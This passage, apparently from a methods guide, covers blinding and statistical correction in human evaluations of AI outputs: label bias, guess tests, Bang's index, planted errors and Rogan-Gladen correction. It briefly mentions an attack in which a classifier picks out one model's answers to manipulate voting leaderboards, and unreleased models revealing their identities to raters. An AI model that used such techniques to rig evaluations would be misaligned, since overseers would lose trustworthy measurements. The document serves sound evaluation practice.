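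The researchers could have isolated the effect of blinding by preparing one set of answers and telling a random half of a larger group of physicians which ones came from AI. But they mainly wanted to know whether physicians would be happier with answers they had obtained themselves, so it made sense to let the physicians write the prompts.

About 65% of the sources cited by GPT-o1, one of the systems, did not exist, yet this did not reduce the physicians' satisfaction. Blinding cannot fix a question that leaves out what the evaluator needs to know. Asking whether the cited sources exist and support the advice would have tested the answers better than asking about satisfaction, whether or not the answers were labeled.

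### Naming a particular model or company

A company that compares two AI systems needs to know whether raters prefer one name to another. Few experiments with human participants have tested this, and the two closest don't isolate the effect of the name.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Beforehand, each person read a page introducing either the model they would use or a stronger or weaker one from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have read about GPT-5. People who expected a stronger model than they got initially rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one.

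After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people with inflated expectations had mostly used the weakest models. Another model scored the quality of their work, and the scores depended on the model they had used, not on the page they had read. Morabito and colleagues recommend that studies of this kind hide a model's identity or measure what users expect of it.

That advice seems sound, but the experiment can't show how much a name contributes. The page also gave the model's release year and ability scores, and it never presented a GPT model as Claude or the reverse. Participants also gave a general impression of a model after using it, which reputation can probably influence more than it can influence an answer about one quotation.

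In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults that the same model, GPT-4o, was made by either an American or a Chinese company. The model then argued against each participant's view. Before the conversation, participants had less trust in the good intentions of the "Chinese" model (d = 0.26), but no less in its competence. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how objective they thought the model had been, and it had changed their minds to about the same extent. Both companies were invented, so the results are evidence about the effect of nationality, not of a real developer's reputation.

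The evidence is more direct for LLM judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false model names shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points and could reverse a ranking. In preliminary estimates from *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a judge scored the same document about 0.17 points lower out of 10 when the file name credited an AI model than when it was neutral or named a person.

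People may not react to the names as strongly as LLM judges do, or in the same direction. But removing the names takes almost no effort, so a company can do it without settling that question first. If the names have to stay, the company could measure their effect on its own task by showing the same outputs under different names to randomly assigned raters.

### Raters who built the system or wrote the rubric

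A rater may also want the system to do well. This is a separate problem, because hiding labels does not remove her stake in the result.

Suppose one of the model's developers rates the bus-lane claims, with the verdicts hidden and accepted and rejected claims mixed. She can't just approve the model's verdicts, but she knows its habits and may guess many of them. If the model accepted most of the claims in the sample, she can also raise its agreement score without guessing, even unintentionally, by answering "fully" whenever she is in doubt. When comparing two systems, she is also the person most likely to recognise her own system's writing.

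A developer who rates the items might also choose which claims to include, decide whether "partly" counts as agreement, or settle disputed cases, and a stake in the result can influence those decisions too.

A rater who wrote the rubric may cause a different problem, even if she doesn't care how the model performs. If her rule is that a quotation supports a claim whenever it contains the same figure, and the model follows that rule, both will accept the bus-lane claim. Their agreement is useful for testing whether the model applies the rule as she intended, but it doesn't show that other readers would consider the claim supported, since many would object that the schools were closed.

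A stake can also lead a rater to score the system lower, for instance if the system threatens her job or she works on a competing product.

The experiments in this section mostly used paid participants or employees who had not built the systems, so they don't show how much having a stake in a system affects ratings. The nearest evidence is probably Beck and colleagues' finding that people with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, but liking AI in general is not the same as having built the system. Some studies do involve people with a stake. The physician who validated items for Fox and colleagues was one of the paper's authors, and Ben Shitrit's team included employees of the study's sponsor. That team gave the analysis to a blinded researcher who had not collected the data, which protects the calculations from bias but not the earlier choices about what to ask and how to prompt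 the models.

The simplest remedy is to have people without a stake do the rating. If only an insider has the expertise, an outsider can choose the items and fix the scoring rules before the insider starts rating. A second expert from outside the company should rate a random part of the sample, and the company should keep the two sets of ratings separate. If the insider is consistently more generous, she may be biased, but she may also know something the second expert doesn't.

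### When the bias favours the system

When raters compare a system with people and know which is which, the bias will usually count against the system. This is most likely for questions of taste or overall quality, as in the literary and advice studies. A system that wins anyway probably has a larger lead than the ratings show, and one that loses narrowly may have lost because of the bias.

The bias favours the system when raters think a person wrote its output or had the main role in writing it. A note such as "drafted by our analysts with AI assistance" could make raters overlook errors, if the fallacy experiment is a good guide. A reputation as the newest or most capable model probably also raises ratings, while an outdated name may lower them.

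If raters penalize two systems equally because both are labeled "AI", both scores fall but the difference between them stays the same. A label that affects only flawed outputs would change the difference. In the fallacy experiment, sound comments scored about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones when the comments had no label, but only half a point higher when all were labeled "human". A careful system and a careless one could therefore get more similar ratings if raters believed that people had written everything.

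When raters check a visible verdict, the word "AI" could make them more critical, while the verdict itself makes them more likely to agree. The verdict seems to have the larger effect. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's suggestions raised agreement sharply whether or not workers saw a note attributing them to AI. For the bus-lane item, removing "System's" from "System's label: Supported" would therefore change ratings much less than removing the whole line.

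## Checking whether the source stayed hidden

Removing a model's name hides the source only if raters can't work it out from the text. A company that wants to call its raters source-blinded should therefore find out what they believed about the source, and why.

### Clues that remain without the name

In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026) gave three chatbots 40 questions that parents might ask about this childhood bleeding disorder. Three clinicians scored the answers without seeing the models' names. But the answers differed in length, averaging 284 words for GPT-5.3-mini, 328 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 473 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model also kept the same code letter throughout, so every answer marked "B" came from Gemini. Dinç and colleagues sensibly call their method "model-name blinding", because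 a reviewer could still have recognised a model from the length, formatting or recurring phrases of its answers.

The fixed letters could have influenced the scores even if no reviewer connected B with Gemini. A reviewer who found the first few B answers long and thorough might have expected the same of the rest. On completeness, all three reviewers gave a 4 to every answer from A and C, and a 5 to 38 of the 40 from B. In six of the seven categories, the three reviewers agreed on the score for every one of the 120 answers. They may have been partly scoring the letter, but a coarse scale, explicit criteria and mostly good answers could also have produced this pattern. Dinç and colleagues explain the agreement in this second way. Assigning the letters afresh for each question would have ruled out the letters as a cause, with very little extra work.

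A voice is harder to disguise. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared a speech translation app with certified medical interpreters. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings that did not name the translator, but the app always used the same synthetic voice. On five-point scales, the interpreters led by 1.13 points for fluency and by only 0.07 for accurate terminology. Singh and colleagues think some clinicians may have recognised the app and rated it lower as a result. That is plausible, but the ratings can't show how much this affected the scores, because an unnatural voice is also a legitimate reason for a low fluency score. The clinicians could have judged terminology, though not fluency, from transcripts, which would have hidden the voice.

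Experienced readers can also identify the source from the text itself. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked freelancers whether a person or AI had written each of 300 articles, half of them by AI. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. Four others who did not use language models for writing did little better than chance on a batch of 60. They detected 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users.

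The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They noticed words such as "crucial", lists of exactly three things, and quotations that all sounded alike. One of them relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing and missed all 30 articles that a model had written with instructions to sound human. Russell and colleagues had also told everyone to look for AI text, and the articles were up to 1,000 words long. A rater who reads a one-sentence explanation while thinking about journey times has much less evidence of its source.

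Text also contains enough information to tell one model from another. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five chatbots, and it identified the source of 97.1% of new texts, against 20% expected by chance. Shuffling the words made little difference, so much of the information lies in word choice. Raters won't have studied 50,000 labelled texts, so this figure doesn't estimate how often people recognise a model.

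Raters who can talk to a system may be able to identify it by asking. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, discards votes if a model reveals its identity. Even so, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that asking models who they were identified 64 unreleased ones, while 14 others stayed anonymous. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could instead train a classifier to pick out one model's answers. A company can prevent raters from questioning a model by giving them stored answers, after searching those answers for phrases in which the model names itself or its maker.

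### Asking the raters

Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, removed model names and formatting from five AI systems' advice on a blood cancer and gave all the texts the same layout. They report that none of the three specialists who rated the advice mentioned recognising a system, but they don't describe asking, and a specialist may not volunteer a suspicion. A formal check would have been particularly useful because at least one author is affiliated with HopeAI, which made the highest-scoring system.

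*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents AQAT:RoB, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies where people assess a language model's answers to medical questions. One item covers how the researchers hid the source of the answers and whether this worked. Ye and colleagues warn that style can reveal the source, and suggest asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI answers. In a pilot on 16 studies, pairs of assessors agreed on 86.1% of their judgements across the whole tool (kappa 0.70).

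The advice is sound but doesn't specify when to ask, how to score the guesses or how much recognition is too much. The item also covers only the source, so a study could satisfy it even if its raters saw the verdict they were checking.

For a company that compares its model's explanations with those of its staff, a guess test could work like this:

1. Wait until the rater has finished all her ratings, then lock them.
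2. Before mentioning AI, ask whether she formed any idea of where the explanations came from.
3. Tell her that a model wrote some of them and people wrote the others.
4. Show her a random selection from both sources, one at a time and in the same format as before.
5. Collect all her guesses before telling her which were right.

Each explanation in the fourth step comes with these questions:

> Who do you think wrote this? AI / A person / Don't know
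>
> How confident are you, from 0% to 100%?
>
> What made you think so?
>
> When did you first think so? While I was rating it / Only now

Asking the rater to guess the sources before she has finished rating would encourage her to look for signs of AI in the remaining items. Asking after she has heard the results would let her base her guesses on them, for instance by attributing the best explanations to whichever side won.

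If the form has no "don't know" option, a rater with no idea has to guess and will be right about half the time. The analyst then can't distinguish her from someone who recognised a few texts and misjudged a few others. Some raters will choose "don't know" to avoid looking foolish, so the form could also ask them for their best guess.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers show. It is still worth recording because a rater's beliefs can affect her scores even when they are wrong, and a firm belief probably affects them more than a hunch. A belief she formed only during the guess test can't have affected her earlier ratings.

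The raters' reasons can reveal a clue that the company could remove, such as a recurring opening phrase. If the company is comparing several models, it should also ask raters whether any texts seemed to come from the same system, because a rater may have learned to recognize one system's texts and think of them as the good ones without being able to name the system.

### Bang's blinding index

Clinical researchers summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index. For the texts from one source, it is

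(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers

The denominator includes "don't know" answers. The index is 1 if every guess is correct and −1 if every guess is incorrect. It is 0 if correct and incorrect guesses are equal in number, or if everyone answers "don't know".

Suppose raters give 60 answers about the model's explanations: 33 "AI", 12 "a person" and 15 "don't know". The index is (33 − 12) / 60 = 0.35, so correct guesses exceeded incorrect ones by 35% of all answers. For the staff's explanations, the raters answer "a person" 27 times, "AI" 18 times and "don't know" 15 times, which gives (27 − 18) / 60 = 0.15. The raters seem to have recognised some texts from both sources, and the model's more often.

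The company needs both figures to judge whether the raters could tell the sources apart. If the raters had also answered "AI" 33 times and "a person" 12 times for the staff's explanations, the second index would have been −0.35. This would have shown a habit of answering "AI" regardless of the source.

The same calculation works for Russell and colleagues' readers, although they had no "don't know" option. Based on the frequent users' average results for the first 60 articles, the index is about 0.85 for AI articles and over 0.9 for human ones. For the inexperienced readers, it is 0.13 for AI articles and slightly below zero for human ones. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, so the company should also calculate the index for each rater.

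### Guesses far below chance

In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists could recognise AI-written treatment plans. Body dysmorphic disorder is a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. The plans were exposure hierarchies, which are graded lists of exercises that help a patient face feared situations, such as going out without make-up.

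Three specialists rated 72 hierarchies by GPT-5 and 18 by clinicians. The researchers told them that trainees had written the hierarchies, which hid the study's purpose and gave the specialists little reason to think about AI. Afterwards, the researchers revealed that AI had written some and showed each specialist 18 pairs, each with one hierarchy by GPT-5 and one by a clinician. The specialists picked out the AI version in 17 of 54 comparisons.

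Bang's index is meant for guesses about single texts, but its arithmetic also works for pairs:

| Specialist | Correct | Incorrect | (Correct − incorrect) / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 17 | −0.89 |
| All three | 17 | 37 | −0.37 |
| Without specialist 3 | 16 | 20 | −0.11 |

The overall result is significantly below chance (p = 0.009), but this is mostly due to the third specialist. Without her, the result is compatible with guessing.

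A strongly negative result doesn't mean that blinding worked especially well. Someone guessing at random would get about nine of 18 pairs right. To get only one right, a specialist has to choose consistently, which may mean that she can tell the two kinds of text apart but mixes up their sources. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that the specialists expected AI to do worse and attributed the hierarchies they preferred to clinicians. If a rater holds such a mistaken belief while scoring, it could bias her ratings as much as a correct one would, but in the opposite direction.

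The AI version always appeared at the top of the screen, and the third specialist chose the lower hierarchy 17 times out of 18. She may have had a mistaken theory about AI writing, or she may just have tended to choose the lower one. Randomising the positions would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

The test was also too small to show that the specialists couldn't recognise AI text. The 95% Wilson interval for the first specialist's 10 correct answers runs from 34% to 75%. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, raters identified GPT-4's hierarchies for obsessive-compulsive disorder 67% to 94% of the time. The two studies differed in the model, the disorder and the raters, so the drop in correct identifications can't be attributed to better AI writing alone.

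### Recognition or a guess from quality

In that earlier study, raters also scored the clinicians' hierarchies much higher on most measures. A rater who expected AI to do worse could therefore have identified many of its hierarchies by their quality, without recognising its style.

The difference matters because a guess from quality comes after the judgement and need not have influenced it. Recognition can come first and change the score. To separate them, an analyst can compare guesses about texts that received similar scores. In this invented example, raters scored 40 explanations from each source and then guessed who had written them:

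| | Scored 1–3 | Scored 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's explanations | 24 of 30 guessed "AI" | 2 of 10 guessed "AI" |
| Staff's explanations | 8 of 10 guessed "AI" | 6 of 30 guessed "AI" |

The raters apparently guessed the source from the quality of the explanation. They guessed "AI" for 80% of the low-scoring explanations and 20% of the high-scoring ones, whoever had written them. If they had recognised the model's style, they would have guessed "AI" more often for its explanations than for the staff's at the same score. Their guesses give an index of (26 − 14) / 40 = 0.30 for both sources, which on its own looks like a moderate failure of blinding.

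This comparison needs support from the reasons raters give for their guesses, because a rater who recognises a text as AI-written may score it low on that basis. "It opens with the same phrase every time" suggests that the rater recognised the source, while "It missed the school holidays" suggests that they guessed it from the quality. The question about when the rater first suspected the source may also help, although people don't always remember accurately.

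### Rewriting every text in the same style

A company can try to remove recognisable features before anyone rates the texts. The mildest way is to ask every model for plain text of similar length. In a test with four smaller models, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source model correctly 96.3% of the time from ordinary answers, 93.0% from answers limited to one short paragraph, and 91.4% from answers in plain text. Such instructions make the texts look more alike but leave most of the clues to their source.

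The company can also have another language model rewrite every text in a common style. Sun and colleagues still identified the source with over 90% accuracy after rephrasing or translating the texts, and well above chance after summarising them. In Russell and colleagues' study, the frequent users' majority vote was right about all 60 articles in a batch that included paraphrased AI text, but the researchers had paraphrased only the AI articles. If a company rewrites its staff's texts too, they will pick up the same stock phrases, which will then no longer distinguish the sources. Rewriting may therefore work better with human raters than these results suggest.

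More specialised rewriting can mislead even a classifier. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, trained a model to make one model's news summaries look like another's. Classifiers not involved in the rewriting attributed 70.2% of the results to the intended model. But this replaces a true clue about the source with a false one, and a rater who is sure the wrong model wrote a text still isn't blinded.

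Rewriting can also erase what the company wants to measure. Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations while Claude was more concise. A rewrite that hid the source completely would have to remove such differences, even though raters might reasonably prefer one approach to the other. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity (2025)* reports that after language models had rewritten people's texts, classifiers more often predicted that the writers were older and had stronger moral concerns. Rewritten texts are therefore a poor basis for judging tone, empathy or persuasiveness.

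Rewriting can also remove facts and doubts. Suppose an employee wrote, "The quotation supports the claim only for August, which may not be a typical month." A rewriting model might shorten this to "The quotation supports the claim for August." This removes the reason for doubt, and raters would mark the employee down for the model's omission. The model could also fix a muddled explanation and make the employee's work look better than it was.

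If the company rewrites the texts, it should rewrite all of them with a model that isn't part of the comparison. Someone who doesn't know the sources should then check each rewrite against the original for lost qualifications, corrected errors and new claims. A separate group of raters could score a sample of the originals. If the gap between the scores for the model's texts and the staff's texts shrinks after rewriting, the rewriting may have removed a bias or a real difference in quality, and the company can't tell which from the scores alone. The company also needs to repeat the guess test on the rewritten texts, because a uniform layout doesn't prove that the source is hidden.

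### What to do when raters recognise the source

If the reasons point to a clue the company can remove, such as fixed letters or a signature phrase, the best response is to remove it and collect new ratings from people who haven't seen the items. The original raters already have a belief about the source and may remember the texts.

Keeping the existing ratings but dropping those from people who guessed correctly could leave the company with its least experienced raters, because Russell and colleagues' results suggest that the people who recognise AI text best are those who use it most. It would also keep the ratings of everyone who was confidently wrong. Comparing the scores of raters who guessed correctly, guessed incorrectly or didn't know is useful as a warning, but it can't be used to correct the ratings because these groups may differ in other ways.

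If the company can't remove the clue, it can estimate its effect on ratings by showing the same texts to new raters under randomly assigned labels, as in the label experiments described earlier. If the model leads the staff by 0.6 points and changing the label moves ratings by 0.2, the lead probably doesn't depend on what raters believe about the source. If the lead is only 0.1, the company can't say which source is better. Either way, the company should report that it removed the names but raters could often identify the source, and give the index for each source.

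A narrower question may also help. A rater who thinks an AI wrote an explanation has more room to mark it down when rating its "overall quality" than when judging whether it mentions the school holidays.

When all the items come from one model and the company wants to check that model's hidden verdicts, it matters less if raters recognise the model, because that doesn't tell them which claims it accepted.

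## Analysing and reporting the answers

If raters could see the model's labels, the company has to correct the share of labels they approved before using it to estimate the model's accuracy.

### From approvals to accuracy

The share of verdicts that raters approve, or the endorsement rate (E), depends on three quantities:

- A, the system's accuracy, which is the share of its verdicts that are correct
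- s, the chance that a rater approves a correct verdict
- f, the chance that a rater approves a wrong verdict

Suppose the model labels 1,000 claims and gets 700 right, so A is 0.70. Raters approve 95% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 665 of the 700 correct labels and 120 of the 300 wrong ones, or 785 approvals in all. In symbols:

E = sA + f(1 − A) = 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.785

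A company that reported 78.5% as the model's accuracy would overstate it by 8.5 percentage points. The same raters would understate the accuracy of a model that was right 98% of the time. They would endorse only 93.9% of its labels, because they would wrongly reject more correct labels than they would accept wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the same pattern for LLM judges, whose raw scores tend to be too high for inaccurate systems and too low for accurate ones.

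Endorsement rates also make systems look more alike than they are. In this example, s − f is 0.55, so a 10-point rise in accuracy raises the endorsement rate by only 5.5 points. Two models with accuracies of 70% and 90% would have endorsement rates of 78.5% and 89.5%.

If the company knows s and f, it can work backwards. Subtracting f from both sides of the equation gives E − f = A(s − f), so:

A = (E − f) / (s − f)

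With the figures above, this is (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70.

Rogan and Gladen gave this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Here, a correct verdict corresponds to having the disease, and a rater's approval corresponds to a positive test. In medical terms, s is the sensitivity and 1 − f is the specificity. Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) use the same formula to correct LLM judges' scores.

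The formula fails if s and f are equal. A rater who approves everything has s = f = 1, so she gives a perfect model and a useless one the same score, and no calculation can recover the accuracy from her answers. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rogan and Gladen argued a procedure is only a "test" if it detects disease better than chance. This rater does no better than chance, so her review would not count as a test.

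### Ten approvals out of ten

The physician in Fox and colleagues' study saw ten facts that a model had extracted from consultations, each with the quotation the model had cited for it, and approved all ten. The 95% Wilson interval for the approval rate is 72.2% to 100%. Fox and colleagues conclude that this rules out an extractor whose quotations support its facts less than about 70% of the time.

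That conclusion holds only if the physician rarely approves a wrong fact. If s were 0.95 and f were 0.40, an endorsement rate of 72.2% would imply an accuracy of (0.722 − 0.40) / 0.55, or about 59%. Nobody measured s and f for this physician, so the 59% is an illustration, not a correction of the published result. The table shows how the implied accuracy changes with f when s is fixed at 0.95.

| Chance of approving a wrong verdict (f) | Accuracy if E is 78.5% | Accuracy if E is 72.2%, the lower bound for 10 out of 10 |
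|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 59% |
| 0.60 | 53% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 34% | 9% |

With f at 0.40, the formula turns the observed rate of 100% into an impossible accuracy of 109%. Raters who reject 5% of correct verdicts can't approve everything in the long run, but they can easily approve all of ten items. They would do so about 60% of the time if the system were perfect, and about 9% of the time if its accuracy were 70%.

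### Estimating f from planted errors

The company can estimate f from the share of planted errors that raters approve, and s from the share of confirmed correct items they approve. If raters approve 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of f is 0.40, with a Wilson interval of about 0.28 to 0.54. Even if the company knew that E was 0.785 and s was 0.95, accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.76 because of the uncertainty in f alone.

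In practice, E and s are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in an approximate variance for A:

[E(1 − E)/n + (1 − A)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + A² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of ordinary items, m₀ the number of planted errors and m₁ the number of confirmed correct items. Suppose raters approve 157 of 200 ordinary labels, 20 of 50 planted errors and 95 of 100 correct items. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00084, 0.00043 and 0.00023. Dividing their sum by 0.55² gives a variance of 0.0050 and a standard error of 0.071, so the 95% interval for the accuracy is about 0.56 to 0.84.

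Simple intervals of this kind can be unreliable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which gives 0.55 to 0.83 here.

By contrast, the Wilson interval for the 157 approvals alone is 0.72 to 0.84. If a company presented this as the interval for the model's accuracy, the interval would exclude the company's own best estimate, 0.70.

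Adding ordinary items without adding control items has a limited effect on the simple interval, because s and f remain as uncertain as before. With 2,000 ordinary items instead of 200, the interval would still be about 0.60 to 0.80.

A small control sample can make the correction almost useless. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. A second false positive would have made the corrected estimate negative.

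An estimate below 0% or above 100% means the assumed values of s and f don't fit the observed rate. The samples may be too small, or the control items may differ from the ordinary ones. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examined whether language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, the researchers had only three labels for items outside it, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. They sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as their main results.

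The researchers also disclose that their labelling form showed the LLM judge's verdict. If seeing the verdict drew people towards it, the judge's estimated error rates were too low, and a correction based on them was probably too small. A company that wants to correct an LLM judge's scores should therefore collect human labels without showing the labellers the judge's verdict.

The variance formula also treats every answer as independent. If 200 answers come from only five raters or 20 documents, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, which keeps the data from each paper together. Each round also redraws the sensitivity and specificity, which were estimated from 70 and 94 control cases. A company could resample whole raters or documents in the same way.

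### When planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones

The correction assumes that raters approve natural errors as often as planted ones. If they approve 40% of natural errors but only 20% of planted ones, the company will use f = 0.20 and estimate the accuracy at 0.78 when it is really 0.70.

Planted errors often have features that give them away. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert 1,164 contradictions into conference papers. Human raters examined 50 of them and found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reader could notice such a break in the text without understanding the error.

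Errors can also be too easy to detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but their first errors were so basic that AI models saturated the benchmark in the first tests. To make harder ones, they had to delete necessary information as well as insert mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system detected a larger share of errors as the errors became more blatant, and three of the strongest systems found only 57% to 73% of the subtlest ones.

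The type of error matters for human raters too. Suppose a company's raters approve 18% of errors such as swapped digits and 69% of figures that break the definitions in the instructions, as Beck and colleagues' participants did. Suppose also that s is 0.95 and E is 0.785. If the company plants equal numbers of both kinds of error, it will calculate f as 0.435 and the accuracy as 68%. But if four-fifths of the model's natural errors break a definition, the true f is about 0.59 and the true accuracy about 54%. The company should therefore weight its results for each kind of error by how common that kind is among natural errors.

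The company will know those proportions only if someone has looked for natural errors independently. If it can test the verdict blind, collecting blinded answers for a random sample may be simpler than planting errors. It can then combine those answers with the endorsements using PPI++, a method that Fiedler (2026) tests on LLM judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

Suppose raters approve 785 of 1,000 labels they can see. For another 100 labels, chosen at random, the same raters give their endorsements and blinded experts judge the claims. The raters approve 80 of these labels, and the experts agree with 72. The estimate is:

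A = 0.72 + λ(0.785 − 0.80)

The raters approved slightly more labels in the small sample than in the large one, so the formula lowers the experts' figure a little. The weight λ depends on how well the raters' approvals predict the experts' answers. At λ = 0.7, the estimate is 0.71. If raters approve correct and wrong labels equally often, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the blinded answers. PPI++ is therefore safer than the Rogan-Gladen formula when raters defer heavily, although its estimate still depends on the experts being right.

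### Comparing two systems

If a company compares two models but plants errors in the outputs of only one and uses the same s and f for both, it can find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose both models have an accuracy of 70% and s is 0.95 for both, but the second model writes more persuasive explanations, so raters approve 60% of its wrong labels instead of 40%. The second model's endorsement rate is then 84.5%. Using the first model's f of 0.40, the company would estimate the second model's accuracy at 81%, an apparent lead of 11 points.

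Fiedler shows that this can produce large errors with LLM judges. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. The raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at distinguishing correct from wrong answers by Gemma 3 (s − f = 0.09) than by Qwen 2.5 (s − f = 0.38).

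When Fiedler corrected each model's score with its own error rates, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The more careful correction could only show that the data were too weak to compare the models. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

### Cases the system missed

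The analysis above covers only the verdicts in the sample. If the company checks only accepted cases, it can learn how many the system should have rejected, but not how many good cases the system rejected or never found.

The physician approved ten facts, all of which had already passed an automated audit that removes unsupported facts. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore doesn't show whether the audit catches bad facts. The audit had removed nine facts as unsupported across the study's held-out consultations, and none of them was in the sample. The physician's approval also couldn't show how many facts the model had failed to extract.

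The problem is most serious when the system's job is to find something rare. Suppose a model searches 1,000 claims for unsupported ones and flags 50, and blinded raters confirm 45 of the flags. The result of that check would be the same however many unsupported claims the model missed. If five of the other 950 claims are unsupported, the model found 45 out of 50, or 90%. If 200 are unsupported, it found 45 out of 245, or 18%.

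Medical researchers have the same difficulty, because they often confirm a diagnosis only in people who test positive. Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that to estimate both error rates, researchers usually need to confirm independently whether each person has the disease.

The company therefore has to check some of the claims that the model didn't flag, and the sample may need to be large. If raters check 100 of the 950 and find no unsupported claims, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 3.7%, or about 35 claims. The model could still have found only 45 of 80 unsupported claims, or 56%. If raters can see the model's verdicts, the company also needs separate values of s and f for flagged and unflagged claims, because a rater may be more willing to challenge one verdict than the other.

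### What a report should state

Many published evaluations don't say what the raters knew. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies. Of these, 41 (29%) explicitly reported blinded evaluation, 20 (14%) used unblinded evaluation, and 80 (56%) gave no information. (These counts add up to 141.) The review covers studies published by 2024, so reporting may have changed since. It also counts only source blinding, so raters in some of the 41 studies may still have seen the verdict they were checking.

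A report should label every rate as an endorsement or a measurement. Fox and colleagues do this for each part of their human validation and explain which items they could not blind and why.

Endorsement rates and rates of independent agreement should never be pooled. In one sitting, Fox and colleagues' physician approved all 24 extracted facts, repairs and rejections that she could see, and independently gave the same severity grade as the models for 14 of 20 facts. Adding these together would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which measures neither endorsement nor agreement. Measurements of different things shouldn't be pooled either.

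A report should also give separate figures for first and revised answers. In a later sitting, the same physician graded facts whose absence had caused the system to flag a note. The system had graded ten of these facts as critical. The physician agreed on one at first, and on six after seeing the system's grades and reasons. Reporting only the second figure would have hidden most of the disagreement.

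The first answer could still be wrong. The physician graded 24 facts in under eight minutes, although each came with a full consultation transcript. Some of her reasons for changing a grade were also substantial, such as noticing that a cough with calf symptoms could indicate a blood clot in the lungs. Fox and colleagues report both results, with the blinded one first, so readers can weigh these explanations themselves.

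The report should say who the raters were, whether they had a stake in the result and exactly what they saw, not just that they were "blind". The abstract of *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes two annotators who worked independently and "blind to the scores", and who agreed with a model's correctness labels on all ten answers they checked. The scores were the system's confidence ratings, so a reader of the abstract can't tell whether the annotators could see the correctness labels. If they could, they were endorsing the labels rather than reaching the same ones on their own. Venkat and Anjali do say that this was a pilot and that nobody has yet done a full human audit.

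Readers need the counts behind each percentage, including the number of "can't tell" answers. In Fox and colleagues' study, a physician looked for real omissions among ten findings that a panel of models had rejected. She found none but abstained on two. The Wilson upper bound is 27.8% counting the abstentions in the denominator and 32.4% excluding them. The researchers report both figures and explain that she abstained because the items showed only part of the clinical note.

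### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose one of the model's developers looks at ten claims that the model accepted, with the label "Supported" on the screen, and approves every label. The company then writes:

> Expert validation confirmed that the model's labels are 100% accurate (10/10).

A correct version would be:

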